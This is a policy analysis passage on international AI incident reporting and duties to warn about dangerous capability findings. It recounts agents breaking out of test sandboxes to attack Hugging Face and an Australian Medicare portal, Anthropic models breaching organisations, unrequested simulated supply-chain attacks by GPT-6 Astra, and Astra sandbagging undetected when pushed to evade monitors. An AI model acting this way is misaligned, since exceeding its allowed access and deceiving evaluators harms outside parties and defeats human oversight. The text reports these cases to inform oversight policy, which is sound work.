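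In its July statement, OpenAI also cited AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". That is a fair conclusion about tests of hacking ability, though OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that it says would have caught the attack.

### The Medicare portal

A month before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody had noticed. The agent was researching medical spending and had failed to get unpublished data from another public body. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files from the portal. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the data were aggregated and contained no personal information.

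This happened on 18 June by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's account, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) relays, and at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI told the government on 10 September. The two official dates are 84 days apart, though on a single clock the gap was just under 83. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. In Australian time, the delay breaks down like this:

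| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody; OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by the end of this period, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI, and from 11 September the agency that runs the portal, Services Australia |

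OpenAI sent its email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff opened it about a day and a half later, during a daily check, and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The news did not reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator or Australia's AI Safety Institute until 19 September.

The wording of the email probably slowed the response. It included the important facts, that an OpenAI model had found a way into the server and read internal files, but it reported them as a "security vulnerability", like a routine bug report. The event could count as a laboratory finding, since a model in training can discover flaws like this one, or as a break-in at a government agency. The staff who opened the email at first treated it as a potential vulnerability.

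A contact point staffed day and night, like the one the nuclear convention requires, would have saved most of the last nine days. A legal deadline for developers could have removed most of the 29 days before that. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, which depended on how closely OpenAI was watching its own models.

#### What the Australian inquiries found

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October, OpenAI admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, testified that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in an unexpected way, Infobae reports. He credited this with a much faster warning in another case, in which an agent got into a crime research database in New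 South Wales and, by OpenAI's own account, the company told the state government within 48 hours. By September, investigators knew of at least four Australian government sites that OpenAI's agents had entered.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so.

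The government's own rapid review ended in November with 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted them all. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that he did not publish the findings behind them. It quotes the third recommendation, which asks the government to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this is not yet a duty. Albanese plans to introduce legislation in 2027, along with a regulator that would run its own evaluations of AI models.

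The phrase "misaligned behaviour" could cover more than the incident that prompted it. A model can misbehave inside a test, so a law that kept the phrase might require a company to report what it saw in a simulation. A law that covered only "agentic cyber incidents" would probably not require a report until an agent had got into someone's system. The Australian government has not said which it wants.

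### Other tests that reached real targets

After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and reported on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations, in some cases as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package published by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. A fourth case became public in September. All four resulted from the misconfiguration described earlier.

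These cases are weaker evidence than the Hugging Face attack that models are willing to break rules, and stronger evidence that people set up the tests badly. In that attack, OpenAI's agents had to defeat the controls around them, and some carried on after noting in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised. A foreign government would want to know which kind of failure it was dealing with, because it can ask a developer to fix a misconfigured network within a day, but a model that works around barriers may do so again elsewhere.

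AISI, a government institute whose purpose is to test models safely, has run into the same problem. Models took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs with live internet access, or about one run in 12. The count doesn't measure severity, so it indicates how often models take such actions but not how much damage they do.

### Attacks that stayed inside a simulation

In September AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests, switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people would install. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The tests ran in a simulation,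 so no real software was affected.

Mythos 5 and Astra each planted harmful software where others would pick it up. Mythos 5's package reached 15 real systems because a network had the wrong settings, while Astra's attack reached none because AISI had built the entire environment. Astra's behavior is more alarming, since its attack was unrequested and it repeated the attack in more than a quarter of its runs. AISI's percentages are therefore more useful than a list of victims for ranking models by how dangerous they are, though anyone cleaning up infected machines would need the list.

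### Where to draw the line

The cases above show that neither the model's location nor the developer's intention reliably separates a laboratory finding from a real-world event. OpenAI's agents were running in an evaluation environment throughout the Hugging Face attack, and the model that led it was never on sale, so the attack would count as a test if location were the criterion. If intention were the criterion, neither company would have been involved in an incident, because OpenAI meant to measure hacking skill and Anthropic meant to attack a simulated network. California's exclusion for behaviour that an evaluation was "designed to elicit" relies on intention in this way.

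It is better to classify an AI system's action by where its effects occur. The action is a real-world event if it affects a person or system outside the environment that the testers control or have permission to use, regardless of the model version or the developer's intent. Otherwise, it is a laboratory finding. "Control" has to mean actual control. Anthropic's testers believed that their environment was closed, so a definition based on their belief would classify three real break-ins as laboratory findings.

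Five awkward cases show how well the line holds up:

| Case | What the action reached | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An agent copies unpublished Medicare statistics | A government server | Event, even though no patient records were involved |
| Mythos 5 submits malicious code to a GitHub project, whose maintainer does not accept it | A real project | Event, and a near miss |
| An OpenAI agent tries to get onto the internet on 8 May and fails | Nothing outside OpenAI | Finding |
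| Agents take over an internal OpenAI service in June and July | OpenAI's systems, beyond the sandbox | Event on a strict reading |
| GPT-6 Astra attacks simulated software | Nothing real | Finding |

The second and third attempts both failed, but they are classified differently because of who stopped them. OpenAI's own barriers held on 8 May, so the test worked as it should. On GitHub, the testers' barriers had already failed, and an outsider had to deal with the attack. The same distinction helps classify the Medicare agent's earlier, unsuccessful approach to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If the agent only requested data and was refused, nothing worth recording happened. If it tried to force its way in, the institute's defences stopped it and the attempt was a near miss. The published accounts support either reading.

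The takeover of OpenAI's internal service is harder to classify. No outsider was harmed, and a company may reasonably consider what its software does on its own network to be its own business. Treating every such episode as an event would also include many trivial cases. But agents had seized administrator rights on a machine outside their sandbox, and six days after staff discovered this, other agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The strict reading seems right for anything that serious, though the news would be of little use to another state unless the affected system could provide a route to the outside world, as this one did.

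If incidents are judged by their effects outside the laboratory, this story starts 46 days before the July break-in that made the news. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run used other people's accounts to create a repository on Hugging Face. The damage was slight, and OpenAI has no evidence of a link with the July attack, but a third party was affected. At about that time, a team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised internet access, though not necessarily this act. The criterion could have helped staff recognise that something had left the laboratory, but only if they had been looking for effects outside it.

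The line does not measure how serious an event is, as the uploaded workbook files showed, so a combined rule would also need a measure of severity.

According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A strong hacking result is therefore a warning both that attackers may one day have such a model and that the next round of tests may reach someone else's network. The second risk exists before any decision to release the model, and it grows as models get better at hacking.

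While taking over an internal service, OpenAI's agents discovered a previously unknown flaw in JFrog software that other organisations also run. The agents exploited the flaw only within OpenAI at first, but every other user of the software had the same weakness. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face, and would have had just as much reason to report it if no agent had left the sandbox.

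## Would a duty to warn about findings do more good than harm?

OpenAI's report to JFrog was an easy warning to give because it concerned a single flaw that the recipient could fix. A government that had to warn others about a dangerous AI capability would have a harder job, because no single repair removes the danger and the recipient may be a rival. Supporters of such a duty argue that a warning sent after the harm comes too late. Critics can reply that the duty would produce false alarms, discourage testing and expose secrets, and that nobody has agreed which findings should require a warning.

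### The case for not waiting

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, make the most detailed case for acting on some AI risks before harm. They gathered 27 features of an incident that might matter, drawing on AI laws, incident databases and older fields such as banking and aviation, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor works through these in order:

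1. Did an AI system help cause the incident? If not, the assessor drops it.
2. Does the system belong to an excluded field, such as defence? Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions.
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor adds up their harm.
5. Has the harm reached one of the top two levels of a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
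6. Does containing its spread across borders need international coordination? If so, escalate.
7. Has it done irreversible harm that needs coordination because of its effects in other countries? If so, escalate.
8. Was it a near miss, or a sign of a serious hazard that others may share? If so, send an alert.

Escalation calls for an international response, while an alert only passes on information or offers help.

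The check for immediate escalation can be met before anyone has confirmed harm. It covers the help with weapons, theft of model weights and loss of control described earlier. Gomez and colleagues word it so that doubt favours escalation. A theft qualifies unless someone has confirmed that the weights are contained, and loss of control qualifies if the developer lacks a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down.

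The three conditions for opening the gate (little time, likely irreversible harm and no single party with the full picture) don't require that a model be in use, so they can also be applied to a laboratory finding. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI and Anthropic knew what the model could do but not which networks were weak, and the owners of those networks couldn't see the test. Time was fairly short, about four months if the first ARTEX attacks are the comparison. But it is hard to say that severe, irreversible harm was likely, because few people had the model and a test cannot show what they would do with it. The harm from a finding about pathogens would be more severe, but its likelihood would be even harder to judge.

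Gomez and colleagues stop at risks seen in real use, and all ten incidents on which they tried the criteria happened outside a laboratory:

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | The GTG-1002 espionage campaign; sexualised deepfakes made with the Grok image generator, at about 6,700 images an hour at the peak; signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts among about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users; two disinformation operations linked to Russian military intelligence |
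| Alert (2) | An unsecured database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens; a coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work |
| No action (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India, where nobody had confirmed that AI played a part; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to tell the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

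Most of these results seem sensible, but they are weak evidence that the criteria work. Gomez and colleagues both chose and judged the incidents, and they accept that other assessors might decide differently. They also dropped the military case to test an exclusion for defence, although their criteria have none. The exercise can't show how the criteria would sort test results. If the criteria did apply to a test result, it would most naturally fall under the last step and lead to an alert, since a dangerous ability is arguably a serious hazard that other countries may share.

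The argument for mandatory incident reporting also applies to laboratory findings, because the developers who hold nearly all the early evidence have the least institutional incentive to report it, whether it comes from a test or an incident.

Their advice to assume the worst is harder to apply to findings. They score irreversibility from 0 (everything can be recovered) to 1 (nothing can) and tell assessors to begin with the highest score that the first reports allow, because a government that downgrades an incident too early may permanently lose options. This makes sense for stolen models, because thefts are few and each is a definite event. But almost any result about pathogens could in principle end in an irreversible disaster, so an assessor who started from the worst case would treat weak and strong results alike.

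### Capability tests as the alarm

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, propose using capability tests to raise the alarm. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and in 2025 China's national emergency plan put AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues would make regular dangerous capability evaluations part of the monitoring phase. They compare a developer watching its models for dangerous abilities to the China Earthquake Administration watching for tremors. If the authorities wait until a model shows a harmful ability in the real world, an emergency may already be under way.

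A capability test is more like a geological survey that finds a fault under a city than like an earthquake early-warning network. The network detects the first waves of a quake that has already begun and gives people a few seconds before the stronger shaking arrives. The neighbours would want to see the survey, but they would use it to strengthen their buildings over the following years.

Zhang and colleagues are also writing about warnings inside one country. They cite developers that have promised to tell their own governments about dangerous models. Google DeepMind, for example, promised in 2025 to share information with the appropriate authorities when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. That would cover warnings from developers to governments but not warnings between governments. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024)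 reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other scientists met in Venice that September. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they urged national safety authorities to agree on tripwires, incident reporting and "early-warning thresholds" for model capabilities. They left open whether a government must tell the others when one of its developers crosses a tripwire.

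### False alarms

Anyone who must report every worrying result will send many reports that lead nowhere, and the people who receive them may stop paying attention. The FDA's experience with drug trials is the best evidence for this objection. Its office for blood and cancer drugs received an average of 17,686 urgent safety reports a year from 2006 to 2014. In 2010 the agency issued a rule that clarified what companies had to send, partly to cut the number of useless reports.

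FDA officials led by Jonathan Jarow and Sean Khozin then checked whether the rule had worked. For *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), they drew a random sample of 160 reports that companies sent to the office in 2015, and judged only 22 (14 per cent) informative. The number of reports per drug had risen slightly since the rule. According to Mezher's *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (2016), 54 per cent of the sample described reactions that the drug's documentation already listed. Only 38 reports met all three criteria for urgent reporting, which require an event to be serious, unexpected and suspected to result from the drug. Of those, 16 concerned events that the officials classed as anticipated, leaving the 22 informative ones.

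The flood of reports takes time to read, and it can also hide real problems. Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* reports that Meredith Chuk, an FDA medical officer, said in 2017 that it made real safety signals much harder to detect. Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says* reports Jarow's complaint that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often.

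The 14 per cent figure comes from a sample of 160 reports, so the true share could be from about 9 to 20 per cent. Cancer patients are often gravely ill for reasons unrelated to the trial drug, so other FDA offices may receive better reports. The judges worked for the agency that has to read the reports, and they did not estimate how much harm the 22 useful ones prevented.

More importantly for AI, the reports in this study were about patients who had suffered a serious event during a trial, so the large number of reports came from a harm trigger. Jarow, Khozin and their colleagues blamed the number on differing national rules, unclear thresholds for reporting events in aggregate, and companies' fear of liability. All three could also affect a finding trigger, but none of them results from warning before harm occurs.

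Useless reports can also be worth tolerating. The FDA office received about six of them for each useful one (138 against 22). At that ratio, if each useless warning about AI took a foreign government's analyst one day, each useful one would have to save only a little more than six days of work to justify the system. Few companies build the leading models, so even a loose rule would probably produce hundreds of warnings a year at most.

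The calculation changes if each warning goes to a head of government or leads the recipient to ban a product. The objection is therefore strong against sending findings through an emergency channel but much weaker against a routine notice to specialists. This is roughly the difference between an escalation and an alert in Gomez and colleagues' scheme.

### Less testing

A duty to report findings gives companies a reason to investigate less and a reason to hide what they find. The American chemical industry offers much clearer evidence of hiding than of investigating less. In 1991 the EPA, suspecting that many companies had ignored their duty to report substantial risks, opened a compliance audit programme. It invited companies to search their files and hand over studies they should have reported, in return for fixed fines capped at $1 million per company. Companies sent in more than 10,000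 studies.

That total probably overstates deliberate concealment, because a company that was unsure whether an old study qualified had good reason to include it. But the programme didn't end the problem. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay more than $16 million to settle the EPA's claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings. The information included evidence from 1981 that the chemical had passed from a worker to her unborn child.

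The evidence that the duty to report made companies test less is weaker. By 2005 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. Under the law at that time, the agency usually needed some evidence of risk or widespread exposure before it could order a test, so a lack of data helped protect a product from test orders. But testing is expensive, and companies would have skipped much of it even without a duty to report. The chemical record shows that companies withheld bad results, but it only suggests that they avoided producing them.

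A less obvious way for AI developers to avoid a finding is to test with less effort. If a model can complete a simulated attack in 30 per cent of attempts, a developer that makes ten attempts has about a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.7^10), while a developer that makes one attempt has a 30 per cent chance. If one success is enough to trigger a warning, making one attempt instead of ten cuts the developer's chance of having to report by more than two-thirds, and it can still truthfully say that it ran the test.

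A duty to warn could also reduce what governments learn from their own testing, which depends on developers' consent. If a bad result automatically went to a foreign government, some developers would presumably offer less access or offer it later.

The obvious reply is to require testing as well as reporting. The scientists who met in Venice asked states to mandate regular tests for dangerous capabilities and, before release, audits by independent third parties with enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims. If an auditor sets the number of attempts, a developer cannot reduce its chance of a reportable finding by trying only once. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already imposes part of this by requiring providers of the most capable models to evaluate them.

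Voluntary promises don't seem to be enough. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty companies promised to publish their own safety frameworks, and eight have not done so, as Zhang and colleagues note.

A government can also make reporting safer. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company that reports a serious incident does not thereby admit wrongdoing, and the same protection could cover findings. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, recorded the concern in its summary of a Singapore workshop that overly punitive responses to incident reports may discourage companies from being open. The EPA's programme is encouraging because its known, limited fines brought in thousands of studies that years of legal duty had not. But limited penalties aren't enough. A company must also expect to be worse off if it stays silent than if it reports, which requires that somebody can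 inspect its records.

### Exposure

A warning can reveal information that a government or company wants to protect, such as a trade secret or how far ahead a developer is, and it may help someone reproduce the danger. Even a warning with no technical detail may prompt a rival to speed up its own programme.

On 24 July 1945, eight days after the first atomic bomb test in New Mexico, Harry Truman told Joseph Stalin at Potsdam that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Marshal Georgy Zhukov later recalled that Stalin spoke that evening of having Soviet scientists speed up their work. Truman's remark probably made little difference, because Stalin already knew of the project from his spies and the bombing of Hiroshima followed two weeks later. But it shows that a message can spur a rival to work faster without explaining how the technology works.

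The existence of a dangerous ability is often public already. AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview on its website, so Britain would have revealed nothing new by privately sending the same figures to China. The objection that a warning could reveal a dangerous ability is serious for models that the public doesn't know about, such as the internal research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Other governments are also least likely to learn about these models by themselves.

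The burden would also fall unevenly. According to research that Zhang and colleagues review, American laboratories define dangerous capabilities and test for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice but have not adopted it systematically. Only three of thirteen Chinese developers in one survey had published risk evaluation results. If laboratory findings triggered the duty to warn, most warnings between Washington and Beijing might come from Washington, and American officials would ask what they were getting in return. The imbalance may be smaller than the published record suggests, because DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results, and seventeen Chinese companies pledged in 2024 to assess their models before release.

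Some warnings need very little sensitive information. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) concludes that near-term cooperation is most feasible in areas such as incident reporting and shared risk taxonomies, because these don't require governments to share sensitive details or access to computing power. This conclusion supports warnings about incidents more directly than warnings about findings, which may be unknown outside the laboratory.

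Even so, a government could safely share much about a finding. It could name the type of danger, say whether the testers had removed the safeguards, and tell defenders what to fix first. AISI's April advice on basic security did not help attackers. The government should withhold details that would let someone repeat the result, such as the instructions given to the model, the code of an attack or the changes made to a virus. The H5N1 papers show the limit of this approach, because their useful details were also the dangerous ones.

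*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that officials justify any secrecy by identifying a specific risk, and that they review the decision later. It also recommends setting up a technical channel in advance, through which governments could exchange limited evidence. The post is about incidents with a possible foreign connection, but its rule on secrecy would suit findings better than a general exemption for national security, which could cover almost every result about weapons or hacking.

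A warning that withholds details is also hard for the recipient to check. The Venice statement calls for research on ways to verify a developer's evaluation results without revealing private information. In 2024 such methods were still a research goal, so a government that received a vague warning would have had to take most of it on trust.

### Vagueness

"Dangerous capability" has no agreed meaning, and most developers set their own thresholds. In the 2025 policies that Zhang and colleagues compare, OpenAI has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, while those listed for Anthropic cover weapons engineering and automated AI research. If a duty to warn depended on developers' own thresholds, the same hacking result could require a warning from OpenAI but not from Anthropic.

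Developers can also change what they promise to do when they reach a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The policy director of METR worried that moving away from clear-cut thresholds could let risk rise gradually, without any single step setting off an alarm. A foreign government relying on a developer's threshold would have the same worry and would have no say in the revision.

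A duty to warn would also have to specify in advance whether precautionary classifications count as findings. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether that was a finding.

Harm triggers are vague as well. The EU's law mostly relies on the word "serious", although California defines a catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues found that some legal definitions, such as an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, are hard to apply under time pressure. They recommend agreeing on measurable proxies in advance and trying them on real cases. This should be easier for findings than for harm to fundamental rights, because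 a test produces a number. However, the number means little without the test conditions.

Governments and developers agree fairly well on which abilities to worry about. Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control all appear in the EU's Code of Practice and in China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, has worked with Concordia AI on a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, and its evaluations use some of the same methods as American and British ones. Governments and developers disagree mainly about the level at which an ability becomes dangerous enough to act on. Negotiators could make progress on that disagreement by choosing a few common tests, even if companies keep their own thresholds for other purposes.

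### Broad and narrow triggers

A duty to warn about findings could cover any test result that suggests serious danger, or only a short, agreed list of AI abilities, each tied to a specific test and score. The narrower duty would answer most of the complaint about vagueness, at least until the tests went out of date. It would also reduce false alarms but not eliminate them, because tests can overstate danger as well as miss it.

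Limiting the duty to warn to a few kinds of findings would not remove developers' incentive to avoid thorough testing, and could strengthen it, because they would know exactly which tests to run half-heartedly. Under a broad rule, a company that tests at all will probably have something to report, so it gains less by avoiding any particular result. Either rule would need compulsory tests with outside auditors.

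Another objection to any duty to warn about findings is that it could expose secrets. A narrow rule would disclose fewer secrets, but each warning would reveal more. If one government warned another only twice a year, the recipient would read every warning as a sign of a major advance. Routine notices would attract less attention, so a government worried about spurring a rival might prefer a slightly broader rule with very little detail in each warning.

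A harm trigger has a smaller exposure problem because the attack has already revealed the ability. But the warning comes later, and how much the delay matters depends on the danger. A company can often restore its computers after a break-in, so a late warning about hacking still helps the next victim, but a late warning about an engineered virus may not help anyone in time. The case for a finding trigger is therefore strongest for fast, irreversible dangers, even though the evidence from tests is weaker in biology than in hacking.

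A narrow duty to warn would probably do more good than harm if governments also required developers to test their models. Without a testing requirement, the duty could leave governments knowing less about the most dangerous models than they do now.

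## When is a finding ready to be passed on?

A duty to warn must specify when to warn as well as which dangerous capabilities it covers. A government could warn at the first signal, meaning the earliest test result that suggests a dangerous capability, before anyone has repeated or checked it. It could wait for internal confirmation, when the developer has repeated the result and formally accepted it. Or it could wait until the deployment decision, when the developer chooses to release the model to users outside the company. Waiting longer makes the warning more reliable but leaves the recipient less time to act.

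Existing rules time reporting differently. The FDA's 15-day period starts close to internal confirmation, while the EU's Model Report is due close to the deployment decision.

| Date of the warning | What people know | Who knows it | What another state could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | One result on one version of the model, which may come from chance or a flaw in the test | A few of the developer's staff, and an outside institute if it ran the test | Ask to test the model, start replacing old systems, press for limits on release |
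| Internal confirmation | The result holds up in further tests, perhaps against realistic targets | The developer's leaders, and perhaps their own government | Fix particular weaknesses, brief the operators of important networks |
| Deployment decision | The safeguards, the price and who will get the model | Customers, and soon everyone | Install updates that already exist, watch for attacks |

A warning at the first signal would give a foreign government plenty of time to respond but little idea how. The government responsible for sending the warning might not know of the result itself, since only a handful of company employees may know. Warning other states this early therefore requires a domestic rule that makes developers report within days.

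### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its view of GPT-6 Astra at several stages in 2026, so the dates are easy to compare. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

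OpenAI had reached this view the night before, after several days of evaluations and some expert assessments, and it called the evaluations preliminary. The classification was a precaution, and OpenAI announced it very soon after the first signal.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical | 27 |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training | 16 |
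| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back | 6 |
| 1 September | Judged that Astra met the Critical threshold | 2 |
| 3 September | Began to release Astra | 0 |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that settled the question. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 severe flaws made public more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on these and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened web browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

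This was a much better confirmation than repeating the same test, because the later tasks were new to the model and closer to a real attack. It also produced information a recipient could use. By 1 September OpenAI was reporting the two flaws to the software's maintainers, who could then repair them.

A government that waited for confirmation would have had two days before the release. In its 1 September post, OpenAI declared Astra Critical and announced that its release was near, because it had spent the same weeks finishing the evaluations and preparing the safeguards. By that date it had also resumed training on later versions of Astra. Any developer that works this way will confirm a finding shortly before release, so a rule tied to confirmation will give other states little more notice than one tied to deployment.

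The real margin may have been longer than two days. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the strongest cyber features at first. As long as the safeguards held, other countries had more than two days before criminals could use those features against them, though defenders abroad also had to wait for the tool.

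Some governments did learn more than the public. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that the Trump administration reviewed Astra before release under a voluntary framework that can give officials access for up to 30 days and that the White House does not plan to publish. AISI also tested the model before release. On 7 August OpenAI described its testing with government agencies as still to come, so the first public signal probably came before most of what officials found for themselves.

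Every foreign ministry could read the August statement the day it appeared, so it reached them faster than a diplomatic channel would have. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was working to make Astra generally available. Foreign officials following the news could therefore tell in early August that a possibly Critical model was going to be released to the public. But the statement didn't identify any affected software or give them anyone to contact.

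Without waiting for confirmation, OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of the new standard. If a company finds its evidence strong enough to pause its own work, it has a weak case for withholding that evidence from its government. But a government can't take back a warning once a rival has read it, whereas a company can quickly resume paused work.

### Danger before release

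Some models never reach a deployment decision, so a rule tied to that decision would not have required anyone to mention the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, lists ways a model could cause a catastrophe before release. A thief could copy a model that staff were already using, the developers could misuse it, or a model still in training could copy itself to outside computers. OpenAI also acknowledges, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow as the models become more capable.

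OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what the company did about this. It encrypted saved copies of the model and limited who could open them. Before most staff could use Astra as a coding agent, the model had to pass tests of its behaviour and go through a period of restricted use. Monitoring software also covers all work in which Astra can use tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of the software detecting something worrying. For the most serious alarms, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

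That is a sensible rule for handling doubt inside a company, where a needless pause wastes some computing time. Governments would not want to hear about each of these alarms, but they could reasonably want to know when a developer begins wide internal use of a model with strong hacking ability. That would be a fourth possible date for a notice. The notice should include instructions for recognising the company's agents on a network and a contact to call. It might have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker sooner.

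### Reporting the steps before a dangerous ability

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, would start earlier still. They want developers to report the simpler skills that lead up to a dangerous capability as soon as internal evaluations reveal them. They call these skills precursory capabilities, and define them as those without which the dangerous action would be impossible. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers draw event trees to trace how an accident could happen. Pistillo and Stix give the example of a burglar, who can't rob a vault without knowing how to pick locks, and can't pick locks without steady hands.

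Pistillo and Stix arrange the skills in zones that run from harmless abilities to a "red line", a level of risk that nobody should accept without adequate safeguards. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the lowest zone, a model can work out that others can affect it. Further along, it can reason that it would do better by hiding its goals. Next, it can act on this reasoning, for example by lying about its abilities in a test. Close to the red line, it can do the same under strong oversight.

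They base their case for urgency on a review of 2024 rules and company policies, which they found vague about what to share and late in the timing of disclosure. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May that year and published the safety document 86 days later, on 8 August. They argue that earlier notice gives researchers time to study a risk and build safeguards, and shows whether forecasts of AI progress are accurate.

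They would send the information to national AI safety institutes, which would alert one another when a model reached a listed skill, provided the receiving institute could keep the news secure. Secrecy would increase from zone to zone. For the most sensitive findings, they suggest borrowing the intelligence agencies' "tearline", a part of a secret report that leaves out sources and methods so that partners can read and act on it. There is a precedent for sharing test results. In 2024 the British institute shared its results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart under an agreement between the two. That was a routine exchange between close allies, not a warning.

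#### How much does a precursor tell a government?

A precursor is necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous ability, so nearly every dangerous model will have it, along with many harmless ones. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a precursor test flags all the dangerous models and half of the harmless ones. A positive result would then raise the probability of danger from 10 per cent to only about 18 per cent. The palest zones describe skills that most leading models presumably already have, so alerts about them would be constant. Precursors seem more useful for forecasting what the next few models will do than for warning about the current one.

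The zones are also based on the assumption that a model acquires skills in a set order, but a model might skip some of those skills and reach a dangerous ability by a route that nobody mapped. Pistillo and Stix offer their scheming example as an illustration and recommend more detailed maps.

The scheme does better with some findings that threshold rules would miss. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This belongs in one of the darker zones of the scheming example, and under Pistillo and Stix's proposal OpenAI would have told a safety institute about it. OpenAI saw the behaviour mainly when it instructed the model to do this. Still, the finding weakens the case for waiting for confirmation, because if a model can hide an ability, a second test that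 fails to reproduce the first is a poor reason to call off a warning.

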